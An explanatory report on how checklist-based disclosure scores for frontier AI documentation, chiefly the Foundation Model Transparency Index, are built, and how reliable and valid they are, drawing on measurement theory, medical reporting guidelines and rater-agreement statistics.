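# Checklist Scores for Frontier AI Model Documentation: Reliability and Validity

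## What a disclosure score is and how one is made

A disclosure score is a number that summarises how much an AI developer has published about a model. Raters check a document, or everything a company has made public, against a list of items. They mark each item as reported or missing and add up the marks. The best-known disclosure score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere have published the index three times since 2023, and its scores run from 0 to 100.

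These totals let people rank companies and track the industry from year to year. How much readers can trust them depends on whether a second rater would reach the same total and whether the total measures what readers think it measures.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a developer's description of a model and its limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and many developers cite their paper as the pattern they follow. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a policy report from a US Commerce Department agency, lists the usual contents: basic facts, intended and foreseeable unintended uses, performance figures, a description of the training and test data, and ethical caveats. A system card covers a model as deployed, including the safeguards around it. For the most capable models, the system card is usually the longer document, and it contains most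 of the safety testing.

In practice, the contents vary widely. NTIA compared several early examples. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, listing GitHub's share as 4.5%. For LLaMA 2, Meta disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training method. BLOOMZ, from the research project BigScience, came with a short model card, a detailed card for the dataset and a technical paper. NTIA complained that a reader cannot tell obfuscation from unknowns, since a thin passage on training data may result from an executive's decision or from something about the system. With a checklist, a rater at least looks for the same things in every document.

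People also disagree about who these documents are for. In comments to NTIA, the AI company Hugging Face named a model's prospective users as the audience, and the Association for Computing Machinery named experts and trained members of the community. Mozilla thought cards could give regulators a starting point for investigations, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted cards the average person could understand. Researchers at Berkeley replied, in effect, that long cards were important but that users and affected people were getting little out of them.

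Intermediaries now do much of the reading of AI labs' documents. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the documents into trading cards so that the public can compare models and spot gaps in the safety evidence. Watchdog groups look for what is missing. One of them, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. A disclosure score is a similar effort, since it stands in for documents that most people will never open.

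### What the law now requires

Some of this publishing is now mandatory. California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency laws for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reads much like a checklist. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report giving its website, a means of contact, the release date, the supported languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps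 it took under its published safety framework. A system card or model card that contains all this satisfies the duty, so one document can now be both a scientific report and a legal filing. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes the kind of material it removed and why. The provisions on the report do not specify how detailed the summaries must be.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy by having companies disclose how they manage risk and government bodies check their claims. Using a document this way demands more than confirming that it has a section on risk.

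New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must register by that date. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act requires a transparency report with much the same contents as California's and makes the same allowance for system cards. Its wording on safety frameworks is a little stricter. California requires developers to describe how they approach matters such as risk thresholds, while New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle these matters.

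Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Much of this documentation never reaches the public, so anyone scoring public disclosures cannot assess it.

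### From checklist to total: the FMTI

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe their scoring procedure step by step in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They first wrote 100 yes-or-no items, which they call indicators, and outside researchers and an advisory board reviewed them. Each item has a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. The items fall into three domains, which range from the resources used to build a model to how the model is used.

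| Domain | Items | Subject | Example, in short form | Mean points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Data, computing power and methods that went into the model | Does the developer disclose the computing power used in the final training run? | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | The model's properties, abilities, risks and release | Does the developer disclose its risk thresholds? | 13.8 |
| Downstream | 36 | Use of the model, usage policies and monitoring after release | Does the developer run a public bug bounty that covers the model? | 17.8 |

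Most items concern disclosure alone, but some concern what the developer does, so the total score reflects both. A developer earns the open-weights point by releasing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It earns the bug-bounty point by running a scheme that rewards people for finding flaws. The item on train-test overlap, meaning test material that also appears in the training data, requires the developer to measure the overlap and publish the result.

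A company can also earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. For example, a company that rents its computing power may not know how much energy a training run used. The team still awards the point if the company says so and names the supplier it depends on. It generally does the same when a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the contract. This is fair to the company, but readers still don't learn how much energy was used.

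Next the team gathers information. In 2025 it contacted 23 developers, and seven (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) agreed to submit a report addressing all 100 items for a flagship model. They had four weeks, and up to two more on request. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team compiled the report itself from websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent searched the same kinds of sources in parallel. It found relevant material that the human searchers had missed on 8 to 17 items per company, and missed material that they had found on 4 to 16. The team checked the agent's finds and added the relevant ones to the reports.

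The two routes measure slightly different things. For the seven companies that submitted reports, the score reflects what each was willing to publish when asked. For the other six, the score starts from what searchers could find, so a zero may mean either that the company published nothing or that nobody found the page.

Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 item-company pairs. They agreed on roughly nine in ten and settled the rest by discussion. Because both worked from the same compiled report, their agreement does not test the quality of the earlier search.

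Every company, including those that had submitted nothing, then received its draft scores and had a week to make a first response. Companies went on to clarify or add to their disclosures in emails and meetings. By publication, the average score had risen by 9.71 points, which is close to a quarter of the final average.

The last step is to add up the answers, counting one point for each yes and zero for each no. Because every item is worth the same, topics with more items count for more. Twelve items cover how the developer acquired its data and five cover the model's risks, so data acquisition can change the total more than twice as much as risks can.

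The team scored 13 companies in 2025. Their mean score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's public summary, rounds the 2025 mean to 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) makes its scores differently, using three language models as raters. Each model labels each part of the documentation as detailed, mentioned or absent, the majority label is used, and some parts count more than others toward the total. A company's score therefore depends on choices the company did not make, and there is no obvious reason to expect two schemes to agree.

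### What medicine has already tried

Research on AI disclosure scores is only a few years old. Medical researchers have checked documents against lists for decades, and they have tested the practice in ways that nobody has yet tried on system cards.

Their lists are reporting guidelines, which are published statements of what a research article should contain. The best known is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, which a group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors first issued in 1996. It applies to randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients receive a treatment, and its 2025 edition has 30 items. The group wrote it because many articles left out how the researchers had assigned patients to groups, who knew which treatment a patient was getting, or what became of the patients who dropped out. A doctor who reads about a trial sees only the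 article, so these omissions could make a biased trial look the same as a sound one.

Once journals began to endorse CONSORT, researchers wanted to measure whether it had made any difference. They checked batches of articles against the list and compared the share of items reported before and after a journal's endorsement, or between journals that had and had not endorsed the guideline. A document's adherence is the extent to which it states what a guideline calls for. CONSORT's developers never meant the list to measure how good a trial was, and in 2010 they warned against building a quality score from it.

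Researchers also began counting reported items under other guidelines. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) covers STROBE, a 22-item list for observational studies, in which researchers follow patients without assigning treatments. Human reviewers and language models marked each item in rheumatology papers as adequately reported, not adequately reported or not applicable. The researchers measured how far the raters agreed but not how often they were right, because judging a paper against a guideline requires interpretation and there is no ground truth to check against. System card ratings have no ground truth either, for the same reason.

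In both medicine and AI, outsiders have to judge work from a document written by people with a stake in how the work looks, and a checklist turns that document into a number. So when medical studies find that raters disagree over a vaguely worded item, or that an article can satisfy an item and still give the reader little information, there is good reason to look for the same problems in AI.

The comparison is weak in other ways. An adherence study can draw on hundreds of articles by unrelated teams, whereas the FMTI covers only 13 companies, so a single company can shift the mean substantially. Without IBM, the mean of the other twelve is about 36. A trial report is a few thousand words long, but a system card can exceed a hundred pages, so a rater is much more likely to miss something. Trial researchers have few accepted reasons to omit how they assigned patients, whereas AI developers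 treat training data and computing power as commercial secrets, and SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets from the documents it requires. CONSORT could specify in advance what every report should contain because it covers a fixed study design. Frontier model documentation covers training, testing, release and company policy, none of which has an agreed design. The medical findings on how raters behave probably apply to AI documentation better than those on how much a checklist improves the documents.

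### One total, two cards

This report uses four terms that an invented example can help distinguish. In the example, a checklist has ten items, five on how a developer built its model and five on how it tested the model for safety. Card A earns all five points for building and one for testing. It earns the testing point with a single sentence, which says the company "tested extensively for dangerous capabilities". Card B earns one point for building and all five for testing, so both cards score 6 out of 10.

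Reliability is how consistently repeated scoring of the same document gives the same result. Suppose a second rater does not accept Card A's sentence as a report of a test. She gives Card A 5 and Card B 6, so the cards no longer tie, even though their text has not changed.

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports how people interpret a score. A hospital choosing a model might take 6 out of 10 to mean that the card contains most of what the hospital needs to judge safety. That is true of Card B but not of Card A. Even if both raters agreed perfectly and gave Card A a 6 every time, the hospital would still be wrong about it.

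Reporting quality is how completely and clearly a document describes what somebody did, and conduct quality is how well they did it. Card B fully describes its safety test, in which the team that built the model tried forty prompts once each, but the test was poor. Card A's developer hired outside testers, who made thousands of attempts over several weeks, but it published only one sentence about them. Card B therefore has the better reporting on safety testing, even though Card A's developer did the better work. The hospital could not tell this from the scores, since both cards got a six.

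## Measurement theory: what a total score would have to measure

The hospital mistakenly inferred more from a score of six than the raters had checked. Marking an item as reported establishes only that the document contains a certain kind of statement. People tend to conclude more than that from a high total, and each further conclusion needs its own evidence.

### Four claims behind a high total

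If a system card scores 90 out of 100, the most modest conclusion is that it contains 90 of the listed items. Another rater can check this by scoring the same card, and neither rater has to know how good the model or the testing was.

A high score also does not show that a card is informative. In 2023 and 2024 the FMTI gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues now say that some points in those years went to disclosures that were not useful, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". They rewrote the item for 2025 to require developers to list the capabilities they specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. To find out whether a card informs people, researchers would have to test what some of its intended readers can answer after reading it that they could not answer before.

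Card B received all five testing points for describing a weak test, so the score of 90 does not show that the developer did good work, though some readers will take it that way. Evidence about the quality of the work has to come from outside the card, for instance from test logs or from third parties who repeat the test.

A high total score does not establish that a model is safe, which is the most ambitious conclusion a reader could draw from it. A developer could test carefully, find that its model gives dangerous help, and still earn the points for publishing the result. Safety depends on how the model behaves and where people use it. A hospital, for example, has to worry about wrong drug doses, which a software company can ignore.

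### Validity as an argument

Psychologists faced this problem when testing for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, so they had nothing to check the test results against. They call such a trait a construct. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed checking a test through the predictions of a theory. If the theory links anxiety to a behaviour, people with high scores should show more of that behaviour. If they don't, the test or the theory is flawed.

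The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores, according to *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015). On this view, whether the FMTI is valid depends on what the reader wants to conclude from it.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned the idea into a procedure. Whoever wants to interpret a score writes down every inference between the observed performance and the final conclusion, along with the assumptions behind it. Others can then judge whether the argument is complete and its assumptions plausible. For the hospital, the argument would run roughly like this:

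- The raters marked the card correctly.
- The passages they marked contain what the hospital needs to know about safety testing.
- Those passages are true, and the tests they describe could have found a serious problem.
- The results carry over to the hospital's own patients and staff.

Excellent agreement between raters supports only the first step. Kane does not consider an interpretation valid if it is poorly defined or rests on doubtful assumptions, and an interpretation that claims more needs more support.

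Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* separates support for what a score means from support for what people do with it. The difference matters for the FMTI because Stanford CRFM suggested in the 2023 edition that policymakers could look at the results when deciding which organizations to regulate. A regulator could accept that the score measures disclosure and still doubt that low scorers are the companies that most need regulation.

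Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to computing. They discuss software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a stand-in. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. The software could have predicted costs very accurately and still failed at its purpose. Jacobs and Wallach also insist that validity is a matter of degree, and that evidence can strengthen or weaken the case for it but never simply settle it.

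*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels: a broad and often disputed concept, an explicit definition of it, instruments built to match the definition, and the resulting measurements. It criticizes AI researchers for often jumping from the broad concept straight to the instrument. The FMTI partly fits this description. Wan and colleagues call transparency "a nebulous concept", and the project's definition of it largely consists of the 100 items. In 2023 the team said that the items "comprehensively codify" what transparency means for a developer. Someone who thinks transparency is mainly about whether outsiders can check a company's claims would therefore have to argue for that view item by item.

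Wallach and colleagues also list seven kinds of evidence about validity. Applied to a disclosure score, they raise questions such as these:

| Kind of evidence | Question for a disclosure score |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look reasonable to people who know the companies? |
| Content validity | Do the items cover what matters, leave out what does not, and add up sensibly? |
| Convergent validity | Do other, already validated scores of the same disclosures give similar results? |
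| Discriminant validity | Is the score picking up something else, such as willingness to fill in forms? |
| Predictive validity | Does the score predict anything outside the list, such as whether outsiders can repeat a test? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores confirm what people already know about disclosure? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people start using the score? |

A total score may partly measure a company's willingness to fill in forms. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the team, and they concluded that effort has a considerable influence on scores. Some of this effort increases transparency, since a company that publishes more when asked has become more transparent. But a gap between two companies' scores may partly reflect a difference in staff time rather than in everyday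 openness.

### Reflective and formative measures

Before choosing statistics to test a score, researchers have to decide how its items relate to the property. Avila and colleagues contrast melancholia with life stress. A questionnaire on melancholia might ask about low mood, tiredness and poor sleep. Melancholia causes all three, so a person who becomes more melancholic should score higher on all of them. This is a reflective measure, and its equation is:

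xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the answer to item i, η is the amount of melancholia, λᵢ is how strongly melancholia affects that answer, and εᵢ is random error. Because every item is a sign of melancholia, a researcher can drop one without changing what the questionnaire measures. Adding up the answers also makes sense because the errors tend to cancel out.

A measure of life stress might ask about job loss, divorce and a death in the family. Stress does not cause these events. They add up to the stress, so the equation runs the other way:

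η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

This is a formative measure. Each γ is the contribution of one item, and ζ is everything that contributes to life stress that the list omits. The items may be unrelated, since someone who loses a job need not also lose a parent. Dropping divorce from the list changes what "life stress" means.

### Why the usual statistics mislead

The usual statistic for how well a set of items hangs together is Cronbach's alpha. Its standardised form, which *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* sets out, depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r̄:

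α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, and many researchers treat anything above 0.7 as acceptable. But with 100 items, the length of the FMTI, an average correlation of only 0.05 gives an alpha of 0.84. A long checklist can therefore have a high alpha even if most pairs of items are barely related. Zakariya (2022), in *Cronbach’s alpha in mathematics education research*, warns that a high alpha shows neither that an instrument is reliable nor that it measures a single construct.

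Alpha is at least relevant to a reflective measure, because items with a common cause should correlate, but the items of a formative measure need not. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, states explicitly that internal consistency is not a criterion of validity for formative items. Researchers who use it as one may delete items that correlate poorly with the rest and so remove part of the property from the measure.

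For example, no company disclosed enough in 2025 to earn the FMTI's point for train-test overlap. Because every company scored zero, the item cannot correlate with anything, and a routine check of internal consistency would mark it for removal. Yet readers need this information to judge whether a model's test results mean anything.

A high alpha would also be hard to interpret. If some companies work through the whole form and others ignore it, their scores on unrelated topics will be correlated. Alpha would then be high because of differences in participation.

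Factor analysis has a similar limitation. It looks for a small number of hidden variables that could explain the correlations among items, which suits a reflective measure, where the theory says such a variable exists. But *Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) shows that a good fit does not establish what causes what. The same correlations can fit a model in which the hidden variable affects the outcome and a model in which only the individual items do. The FMTI is also too small for the method, with 13 companies and 4,950 pairs of items.

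### What a formative score needs instead

The items in a formative score define the property it measures, so the choice of items needs to be justified. Kruasom recommends showing that the items are relevant and cover the whole subject, and checking how the results change when an item is left out. The FMTI's basis in earlier research and its outside review are a reasonable start. But only nine items stayed the same between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and 55 were completely new, so the two totals measure somewhat different things.

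The weights also need justification. *Social connection and cognitive health* covers an index of social integration that is a plain sum of its items. Such a sum assumes that the items make up the property exactly, with equal weights and no measurement error, and these assumptions often fail in practice. Avila and colleagues found no consensus on whether researchers should add up formative items. Some accept it for convenience, while others object that low marks on the other items can hide a high mark on one item, even if that item matters most.

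A formative score also needs an outside criterion, because nobody can work out the right weights from the items alone. The property is unobserved, and any set of weights will produce a score. According to *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families*, researchers need at least two other variables that the property affects to estimate such a model. For a disclosure score, these might be how many questions a safety reviewer can answer from the documents and how closely an outside team can reproduce the developer's tests.

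Even then, the total can hide which items account for an association. VanderWeele discusses a study of 76,362 nurses that used a four-item index of social integration, covering religious attendance, community groups, close friends and marriage. The most integrated quarter of the nurses developed coronary heart disease at a rate about 21% lower than the least integrated quarter. When the researchers analyzed the items separately, they found an association for frequent religious attendance but no evidence of one for the other three, so it would have been misleading to conclude that social integration in general protects the heart. Anyone who finds that high disclosure scores are associated with fewer AI incidents should likewise check whether a few items account for the result.

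### Which kind is a disclosure score?

A disclosure score could arguably be treated as reflective, because a company might have a general habit of openness that affects everything it publishes. Wan and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that transparency practices mostly reflect the priority companies give to transparency. Someone who wants to measure corporate culture could treat each item as a sign of it.

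The results fit poorly with the idea that a single habit of openness determines a company's score. In 2023, companies that released their model weights averaged 53% on items about the resources that went into their models, while closed companies averaged 9%. On downstream use, the figures were 49% and 43%. A single habit of openness could explain both gaps only if it mattered far more for some topics than for others. Individual companies are uneven too. AI21 Labs was among the top three scorers in 2025, but it had stopped disclosing its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions, which it had disclosed a year earlier. Commercial secrecy and legal risk probably affect some items much more than others.

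If someone removed every item on risk, the remaining total might still track a company's general openness, but a hospital could not use it to learn whether the documents cover risk. Most readers of a disclosure score want to know what a company has published, so for them the items make up the property the score measures.

A disclosure score is therefore closer to formative, and its simplest form is what Kruasom calls a composite:

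c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

This equation has no term for missing causes, because the scoring rule defines c. In the FMTI every weight is 1, so c is a count. The arithmetic is exact, but the marks may be wrong, so agreement between raters matters more here than Cronbach's alpha.

Calling the count "transparency" is a bigger step because it implies a property that extends beyond the list. Many methodologists doubt that formative measures can support this inference. According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors now reject formative measurement, and several hold that a construct exists independently of the items researchers choose. If they are right, a list of 100 items cannot define transparency, however carefully the items are chosen. The objection is much weaker against the claim that a company disclosed 41 of the 100 items.

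### The case against scoring checklists

Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, object to medical researchers turning reporting checklists into scores. The experts who write a reporting guideline choose its items to help authors write. Developers of a scoring instrument should also test whether users understand the questions, whether the items cover the whole concept and whether different people get the same result. Logullo and colleagues knew of no reporting checklist whose developers had done this. The developers of STREGA, a guideline for genetic studies, tell people not to use it to judge the quality of submitted manuscripts.

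The paper also argues that "reporting quality" has no agreed definition. The threshold for a well-reported article may be 70% of the items in one study and 80% in another. Two articles with the same percentage may omit quite different items. Because a guideline is supposed to list the minimum that every article should contain, the only logical pass mark is 100%, which almost no published article would reach. Researchers also disagree on how to score a single item.

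Logullo and colleagues make one exception, for TRIPOD, a guideline for studies of models that predict a patient's diagnosis or the course of a disease. Its developers wrote a separate form for evaluators. In the original checklist, one item is an instruction to describe the study design or source of data, separately for the data used to develop the model and the data used to validate it. The form turns this into a yes-or-no question and adds that a reference to another article is not enough. A study that both develops and validates a model needs a yes for each part. Gary Collins, one of the paper's four authors, declares his involvement in TRIPOD as an interest, but the example still shows how much raters have to decide for themselves when a checklist item is written as an instruction to authors.

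The criticism applies to some AI checklists more than others. It would apply to anyone who counts how many of the headings in Mitchell's model card paper a developer has filled in, since those headings are a format for authors. SB 53's list is a legal minimum, so a developer that covers 90% of it has broken the law, even though 90% may look good in a ranking. The criticism applies less to the FMTI, whose authors wrote the items for scoring, but they have not tested whether a higher score leaves readers better informed.

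### Completeness as a narrower claim

Counting has a good defense against Logullo and colleagues' criticism if completeness means the share of applicable items on a given list that a document reports. This definition requires no hidden trait called reporting quality, and it gives a score of 60% a plain meaning even if nobody can say whether 60% is good. Logullo and colleagues come close to this view themselves. They accept that a guideline's items define a complete report, and they want developers to publish proper scoring forms, which would make little sense if counting could not work.

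The reply works only if raters know what counts as reported and can tell which items apply to a document. The result also applies only to the list used. Someone can check the claim that a card reports 60% of the FMTI's items, but calling the card 60% complete also assumes that the FMTI includes the right items.

### What the FMTI's authors say a score does not mean

The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index sets out several limits on how its scores should be interpreted. It expects people to mistake the index for a measure of how responsibly companies behave. But a developer that discloses paying data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it would not, so the worse employer would score higher on that item.

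They also warned of "transparency-washing", in which a company uses its disclosures to look trustworthy and fend off scrutiny or regulation. Companies might also game the index by adding a little information on the easiest items or by explaining that they do not share certain facts. Stanford CRFM therefore advised people to consider the index together with other measures of how companies behave.

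Each item is worth one point or none, so the mark doesn't reflect how far a company exceeds the standard or falls short of it. In 2023, the team usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point, and it often gave companies the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. The team acknowledged that some scores might therefore be higher than the documents warranted.

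## Repeat-scoring studies: do raters agree?

Raters may disagree about whether to give a company credit for a borderline disclosure. To find out how often this happens, two people can score the same documents independently and count how many of their marks match. The FMTI team does this for every edition. In 2026, two outsiders did it for a different checklist, under stricter conditions, and agreed much less often.

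### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of marks that match. It can look impressive even when the raters are careless, because two people who tick boxes at random will also match fairly often. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each mark. κ is 0 when the raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

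For the 2023 FMTI, two members of the team scored each of 1,000 item-company pairs. They agreed on 85.2% and reported a kappa of 0.67. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement behind that figure:

pₑ = (0.852 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.55

The 55% is how often two raters would match if each said yes to a random 34% of the items. Both would say yes 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34) and both would say no 44% of the time (0.66 × 0.66). A yes rate of 34% is plausible, since the average score that year was 37. Chance would therefore produce about 550 matches in 1,000. The team had 852, about 300 more, which is two thirds of the 450 additional matches that were possible.

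The team called this "substantial" agreement, a label from a scale the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. The label is only a convention, and readers cannot tell from it how many points a company might gain or lose with a different rater.

Wan and colleagues give raw agreement for all three editions but no kappa for 2025. If both raters said yes equally often, the formula gives a rough kappa for 2024 and 2025. The estimates below use a yes rate of about one half for 2024 and, for 2025, 31%, which was the average score before companies responded to their drafts.

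| Edition | Item-company pairs | Raw agreement | Disagreements per company | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 85.2% | 14.8 | 0.67 (reported) |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 85.3% | 14.7 | about 0.70 (estimated) |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 89.4% | 10.6 | about 0.75 (estimated) |

For the 2023 edition, the team searched the internet for evidence and traced most disagreements to one rater overlooking relevant information or to the two raters interpreting an item differently. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same items and standard for awarding a point, but asked the companies to send in reports. The team hoped to miss less information and have less doubt about what each company meant. Raw agreement rose by only a tenth of a percentage point.

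For 2025 the team rewrote most of the items and gave companies an example of a good disclosure for each. Raw agreement then rose by four points. Clearer items may have helped more than better evidence did, but the companies and models had also changed, and the team had more practice.

### What 138 disagreements do to the ranking

In 2025 the two raters disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 pairs, an average of 10.6 items per company. Their totals for a company usually differ by less than 10.6 points, because some disagreements raise one rater's total and others raise the other's. If the disagreements are independent and equally likely to go either way, the two totals will typically differ by √10.6, or about 3.3 points.

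A company's rank depends on the gap between its score and its neighbour's, and both scores can vary between raters. Under the same assumptions, the gap typically changes by √(2 × 10.6), or about 4.6 points, from one rater to the other. That is as large as most of the gaps in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The table shows how often a second rater, scoring alone, would reverse each neighbouring pair if the published gaps were the first rater's.

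| Company | 2025 score | Lead over next company | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 5 | 12% |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 29% |
| Amazon | 39 | 4 | 16% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | 37% |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 12% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 8 | 3% |

The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from Stanford CRFM. One passage in the 2025 paper gives scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but the average of 40.69 is consistent only with scores of 46 and 31.

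There is about a 56% chance that at least one of the two closest pairs, Google and Amazon or DeepSeek and Meta, would trade places. Larger gaps are much less likely to reverse. AI21 Labs, in third place, leads Anthropic by 20 points, and random disagreement of this size would almost never close that gap. Readers can reasonably conclude that IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs disclosed more than the companies in the middle, but Google's lead over Amazon is weak evidence that it disclosed more.

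These percentages are rough because they assume that the disagreements were spread evenly over the 13 companies, which the published figures do not show. They probably overstate the uncertainty in the final scores, because the two raters discussed their disagreements and could correct plain mistakes. If one rater is stricter than the other with every company, all the totals move together and the order barely changes. But if a rater is stricter with only one company, that company's rank can change a lot. If Google lost 10.6 points this way, it would drop from 41 to about 30, below Meta.

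### Two outside raters and a manual

The FMTI's raters belong to the team that runs the index. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) tested whether two raters from outside their project would find the same information in existing documents. They had designed a form for disclosing what an evaluator did about contamination, which occurs when a model does well on a test because it has had access to the answers or to something close to them.

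The sample had 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 papers introducing new tests, and nine reports by third-party evaluators. The researchers publicly registered their design, statistics and decision rules before anyone began rating. The two raters had not helped design the form or write the manual, and the manual was their only briefing. They rated the documents separately and in different orders.

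A system card may report dozens of tests, so the manual required raters to find the first capability score in the main text and rate only that test. They used a list of search terms to look for eight pieces of information. They marked each one 2 if the document reported it fully, 1 if the document mentioned it without the required detail, 0 if they had searched and found nothing, and "not applicable" if the question made no sense for that test. Every mark above zero needed a page reference.

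The manual's worked example is a system card that gives results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The card breaks the score down by subject, so it earns a 2 for results by subgroup. It describes the software that ran the test only as a "standard internal evaluation stack". An outsider cannot look that up, so the card earns a 1 for how the test was run.

The main results cover 29 of the 41 documents. Both raters judged 35 to be suitable, but six of those were practice documents they had already discussed. Including them would have made agreement look better than it was.

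| Information sought | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | 45% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| How the test was run, and with how much effort | 48% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Whether test items were in the training data | 69% | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Whether the items' source material was in the training data | 79% | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Whether the model's training postdates the answers | 83% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
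| Whether the items follow a familiar pattern | 79% | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Whether the model could find answers during the test | 55% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Whether others could regenerate the test items | 59% | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| All eight together | 65% | 0.46 | 0.66 |

This weighted kappa gives half credit to marks one step apart, such as 1 and 2, and none when "not applicable" is paired with a number. The median of the eight values is 0.21. With 29 documents, the estimates are imprecise; for results by subgroup, the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.47.

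Angulo and colleagues compared these values with how well a rater agreed with himself or herself, rather than using labels such as "substantial". The registered plan was for both raters to score five documents a second time, but only one did, and that rater's two sets of scores had a kappa of 0.84. This evidence is thin because it comes from one person scoring five documents, and it cannot show how well the manual would work for other raters. With so few documents, the 0.84 probably covers all eight items together. If so, it is fairer to compare it with the combined kappa of 0.46, and the gap is smaller than the median of 0.21 suggests.

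### Why kappa can be zero when raters mostly match

Two items in the table have a raw agreement of 79% and a kappa of exactly 0.00. An invented example shows how this can happen. The first rater marks an item as absent in all 29 documents, while the second marks it as absent in 23 and as mentioned in six. They agree on 23 of 29, or 79%. Because the first rater always marks the item as absent, the agreement expected by chance is the share of documents in which the second rater marks it as absent, which is also 79%. Kappa is zero because the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

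When nearly every document gets the same mark on an item, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can reduce kappa to zero. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem. Many disclosure items get nearly uniform marks because hardly anyone discloses the information.

One response is to calculate chance agreement differently. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1, which for a two-way choice sets it at:

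pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of documents that a rater marks as mentioned, averaged over the two raters. In the example π is about 0.10, so chance agreement is about 0.19 and AC1 is (0.79 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about 0.75. The AC2 in the table is the weighted version of AC1. For items that were not rare, Angulo and colleagues decided in advance to treat values below 0.6 as a sign of poor agreement.

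So the same 29 pairs of marks give a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.75. AC1 is high because the raters usually gave the same mark, but it does not show that they can recognize the information when a document contains it. One rater found the information in six documents and the other found it in none, so they never agreed that it was there.

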